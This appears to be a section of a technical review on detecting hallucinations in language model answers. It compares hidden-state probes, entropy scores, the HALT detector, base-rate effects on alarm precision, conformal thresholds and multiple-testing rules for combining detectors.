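A probe trained on hidden states can score well without adding any information beyond what the output already provides. In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, Li, Ma and Wang (2026) first trained a detector on everything available outside the network: the answer, its length and format, the question, the token probabilities and the agreement among repeated answers. They then added the hidden states and measured the change in AUROC.

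Both tasks were in cybersecurity. In the open-ended task, the model reads a description of a software weakness or attack technique and gives its catalogue number. In the other, it answers multiple-choice questions. In the table, the output signals include the full text of the response. The last column is the gain divided by the difference between the output-only score and a perfect score of 1.

| Model and task | Output only | Hidden states only | Both | Gain | Share of remaining gap closed |
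|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, open-ended | 0.971 | 0.915 | 0.975 | 0.004 | 14% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, multiple choice | 0.769 | 0.792 | 0.808 | 0.039 | 17% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, open-ended | 0.989 | 0.944 | 0.991 | 0.002 | 14% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, multiple choice | 0.822 | 0.829 | 0.850 | 0.028 | 16% |

Hidden states alone did much better on the open-ended task than on the other task, but adding them to the output signals improved results there by almost nothing, because the output signals alone had left very little room for improvement. As a share of the room left on each task, the gains are about the same.

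The open-ended task is also an unusual test of hallucination. A response counts as wrong only if it contains a catalogue number that doesn't exist, so a real number for the wrong weakness counts as correct. Because the same numbers can appear in both training and test data, a detector can learn which ones are real, and for Qwen the numbers alone gave an AUROC of 0.98. The multiple-choice result is the better guide to what hidden states might add elsewhere, though it covers only one subject and two small models.

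The measured added value of the hidden states also depends on how well the baseline uses the output. Llama usually explained its choice on the multiple-choice questions. The hidden states seemed to add 0.060 when the baseline included only the text of the chosen option, but 0.039 when it also included the explanation. Studies that compare a probe with perplexity alone are therefore likely to overstate what the model's internals contribute.

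### Detectors that need only token probabilities

If much of the useful information is in the output, a detector might need only the token probabilities from a single answer. Villani and colleagues propose the *Calibrated Entropy Score*, which uses the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities at each step. Entropy is low when one token has most of the probability and high when many tokens are plausible.

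The method first collects the entropies of all tokens in a set of answers known to be correct. For any value $z$, let $F_0(z)$ be the share of these entropies that are at most $z$. For a new answer with average entropy $\bar h$ and highest entropy $h_{\max}$, the score is

$$\text{CES} = \sqrt{F_0(\bar h)\,F_0(h_{\max})}$$

Suppose 70% of the reference tokens have an entropy at or below the new answer's average, and 98% are at or below its maximum. The score is then $\sqrt{0.70 \times 0.98} = 0.83$. Because the score includes the maximum, one very uncertain token can raise it even when the rest of the answer looks ordinary.

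Villani and colleagues tested ten models on eight question sets. For the two models below, the gain over perplexity is tiny. The figures are averages over the eight sets.

| Model | Calibrated Entropy Score | Perplexity | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 0.665 | 0.660 | 0.637 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.678 | 0.674 | 0.578 |

These scores use a reference built from all the answers, correct or not, which worked about as well as one built from only the correct answers. But each experiment used the same 500 answers to build the reference and test the score, so the results don't show how the score performs on new data.

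The paper also proves that the error rates fall exponentially with the length of the answer. For a threshold that corresponds to an average entropy of $\mu$, where correct answers average $\mu_0$, the false-alarm rate over $m$ tokens is at most

$$e^{-2m(\mu - \mu_0)^2/(\ln d)^2}$$

where $d$ is the size of the vocabulary. With 128,000 tokens in the vocabulary and a threshold 0.5 nats above the average, this guarantees a rate below 1% only for answers of about 1,270 tokens or more. The answers in the experiments had at most 256. The proof also assumes that the entropies in a correct answer are independent draws from one distribution, which Villani and colleagues acknowledge is only approximately true. They add that the method works poorly on answers shorter than ten tokens and can't detect errors that the model makes confidently.

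*HALT* (Shapiro, Taneja and Goel, 2026) keeps the order of the tokens as well. Its detector takes the 20 highest log-probabilities at each step, adds five summary features such as entropy, and feeds the sequence to a small bidirectional recurrent network. The network has 5 million parameters and was trained on about 60,000 labelled responses.

The order of the probabilities seems to matter a great deal. With Llama 3.1 8B's probabilities, HALT reached a macro-F1 of 0.67 over ten types of task, while the best classifier that used only averages and similar summaries reached 0.43. A much larger network, trained on the same data but reading the text of the responses instead of the probabilities, reached 0.62. HALT beat this network on all six of the task types that were absent from training, by 0.34 on algorithmic problems but by less than 0.02 on code.

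These tests used teacher forcing on responses that other systems had written. On the model's own answers, HALT's AUROC was 0.90 on SQuAD, 0.65 on CoQA and 0.59 on news summaries. Semantic entropy scored 0.55, 0.78 and 0.47 respectively, but Shapiro and colleagues took those figures from another paper, whose set-up may have differed.

HALT transfers better between tasks than between models. When the version trained on Llama's probabilities was applied to Qwen's, its macro-F1 fell from 0.67 to 0.54, close to the 0.51 of weighted random guessing. Each model therefore needs its own detector. HALT cannot be used with some closed models, because it needs 20 candidate tokens at each step, and the interface that Pawar and colleagues used for GPT-5.4 returned only one.

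### Base rates

A user sees alarms, and AUROC alone doesn't determine how many of them will be right. Suppose a detector checks 1,000 answers, of which 50 are false. It catches 60% of the false ones and raises a false alarm on 10% of the correct ones. That gives 30 hits and 95 false alarms, so only 24% of the alarms are right. In general, if a share $\pi$ of the answers is false, the detector catches a share $t$ of those, and its false-alarm rate is $f$, then

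$$\text{share of alarms that are right} = \frac{\pi t}{\pi t + (1-\pi) f}$$

The table keeps the detector the same and changes only how often the model is wrong.

| False answers per 1,000 | Hits | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 30 | 95 | 24% |
| 200 | 120 | 80 | 60% |
| 500 | 300 | 50 | 86% |

Test sets often contain a higher share of false answers than everyday use. In Villani and colleagues' experiments, the median share was 27%. At that rate, 69% of this detector's alarms would be right, and a developer who measured this in testing could badly overestimate how often alarms will be right in everyday use. If only 5% of answers were false, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 3%, without the detector missing more false answers, for half of the alarms to be right.

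Catching 60% of errors at a 10% false-alarm rate is also better than most of the detectors above would do. If the scores of true and false answers follow bell curves of equal width, this performance corresponds to an AUROC of 0.86. Under the same assumption, a detector with an AUROC of 0.75 would catch only 37% of the errors at that false-alarm rate, and 16% of its alarms would be correct.

Rathmayr and colleagues' results show the effect. With the largest observer and the default threshold, the probe's F1 was 0.76 on all the RAGTruth answers but only 0.40 on those by GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, of which about 10% contained unsupported claims. The probe also ranked these answers somewhat less well, with AUROCs of 0.81 and 0.82.

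Even a detector with many false alarms can be useful if checking the flagged answers takes little effort. In the first example, someone who checks the 125 flagged answers finds 30 of the 50 errors. The error rate among the 875 answers that pass is 2.3%, compared with 5% among all 1,000 answers.

### Calibrated thresholds

To control the false-alarm rate, a user can calibrate the threshold on answers known to be correct. The detector scores each of these $n$ calibration answers. For a new answer, the *conformal p-value* is

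$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of calibration scores at least as high}}{1 + n}$$

If 39 of 999 calibration answers score at least as high as the new one, $p$ is 40/1,000, or 0.04. The rule flags the answer if $p$ is at most a chosen level $\alpha$. If the new answer is correct and comes from the same distribution as the calibration answers, its score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 ranks. The chance of a false alarm is therefore at most $\alpha$, averaged over possible calibration sets.

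This works for any score, however poor, because it controls only the false-alarm rate and doesn't guarantee how many errors the detector will catch. A score of random numbers would also have a false-alarm rate of $\alpha$, and it would catch only a fraction $\alpha$ of the errors.

The guarantee depends on new correct answers resembling the calibration answers. A new task or a new version of the model can break that resemblance. If all scores rise, as they may have for the classifier that flagged everything in Dubanowska and colleagues' tests, the old threshold produces far too many alarms. The remedy is to recalibrate with labeled correct answers from the new task.

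### Combining several signals

Different detectors miss different errors, so combining them can help. Rathmayr and colleagues averaged the scores of their best probe and LettuceDetect, a detector that marks unsupported passages. On RAGTruth, the average reached an AUROC of 0.924, compared with 0.894 for the probe alone and 0.864 for LettuceDetect alone. A user could calibrate a threshold for this average as for any single score.

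Flagging an answer whenever any one of several detectors raises an alarm is riskier. With four independent detectors, each with a false-alarm rate of 10%, at least one would wrongly flag 34% of correct answers. Li, Magesh and Veeravalli (2025), in *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing*, use a stricter rule. They compute a conformal p-value for each of $K$ scores and sort them from lowest to highest. The rule raises an alarm if, for any $j$, the $j$-th lowest is at most

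$$\frac{\alpha}{(1+\epsilon)\left(1 + \frac12 + \dots + \frac1K\right)} \cdot \frac{j}{K}$$

Here $\epsilon$ is a safety margin for the limited size of the calibration set. With four scores, $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\epsilon = 0.5$, the limits are 0.008, 0.016, 0.024 and 0.032.

| | Lowest | Second | Third | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P-value | 0.010 | 0.018 | 0.022 | 0.400 |
| Limit | 0.008 | 0.016 | 0.024 | 0.032 |
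| Within the limit? | no | no | yes | no |

The rule flags this case because three scores are moderately suspicious together, although none is low enough to raise an alarm alone.

With probability at least $1 - \delta$ over the choice of calibration set, the false-alarm rate is at most $\alpha$. This guarantee holds even if the scores are strongly related to each other, but it requires a large calibration set. By the paper's formula, the settings above with $\delta = 0.1$ require about 4,000 correct examples.

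As with a single score, the guarantee covers only cases that resemble the calibration set, and here that set is narrow. Li, Magesh and Veeravalli had the model answer each question 20 times and counted a question as safe only if at least 18 answers passed a ROUGE-L check. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover a correct answer to a question the model gets right 15 times out of 20. The ROUGE-L check also tends to reject long correct answers, so the calibration set may contain too few of them.

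The scores in this study are semantic entropy, a variant of it and two other measures of how similar the sampled answers are. All of them miss a wrong answer that the model repeats every time, and combining them can't fix that. The rule also doesn't limit the share of alarms raised on correct answers, which still depends on how common wrong answers are.
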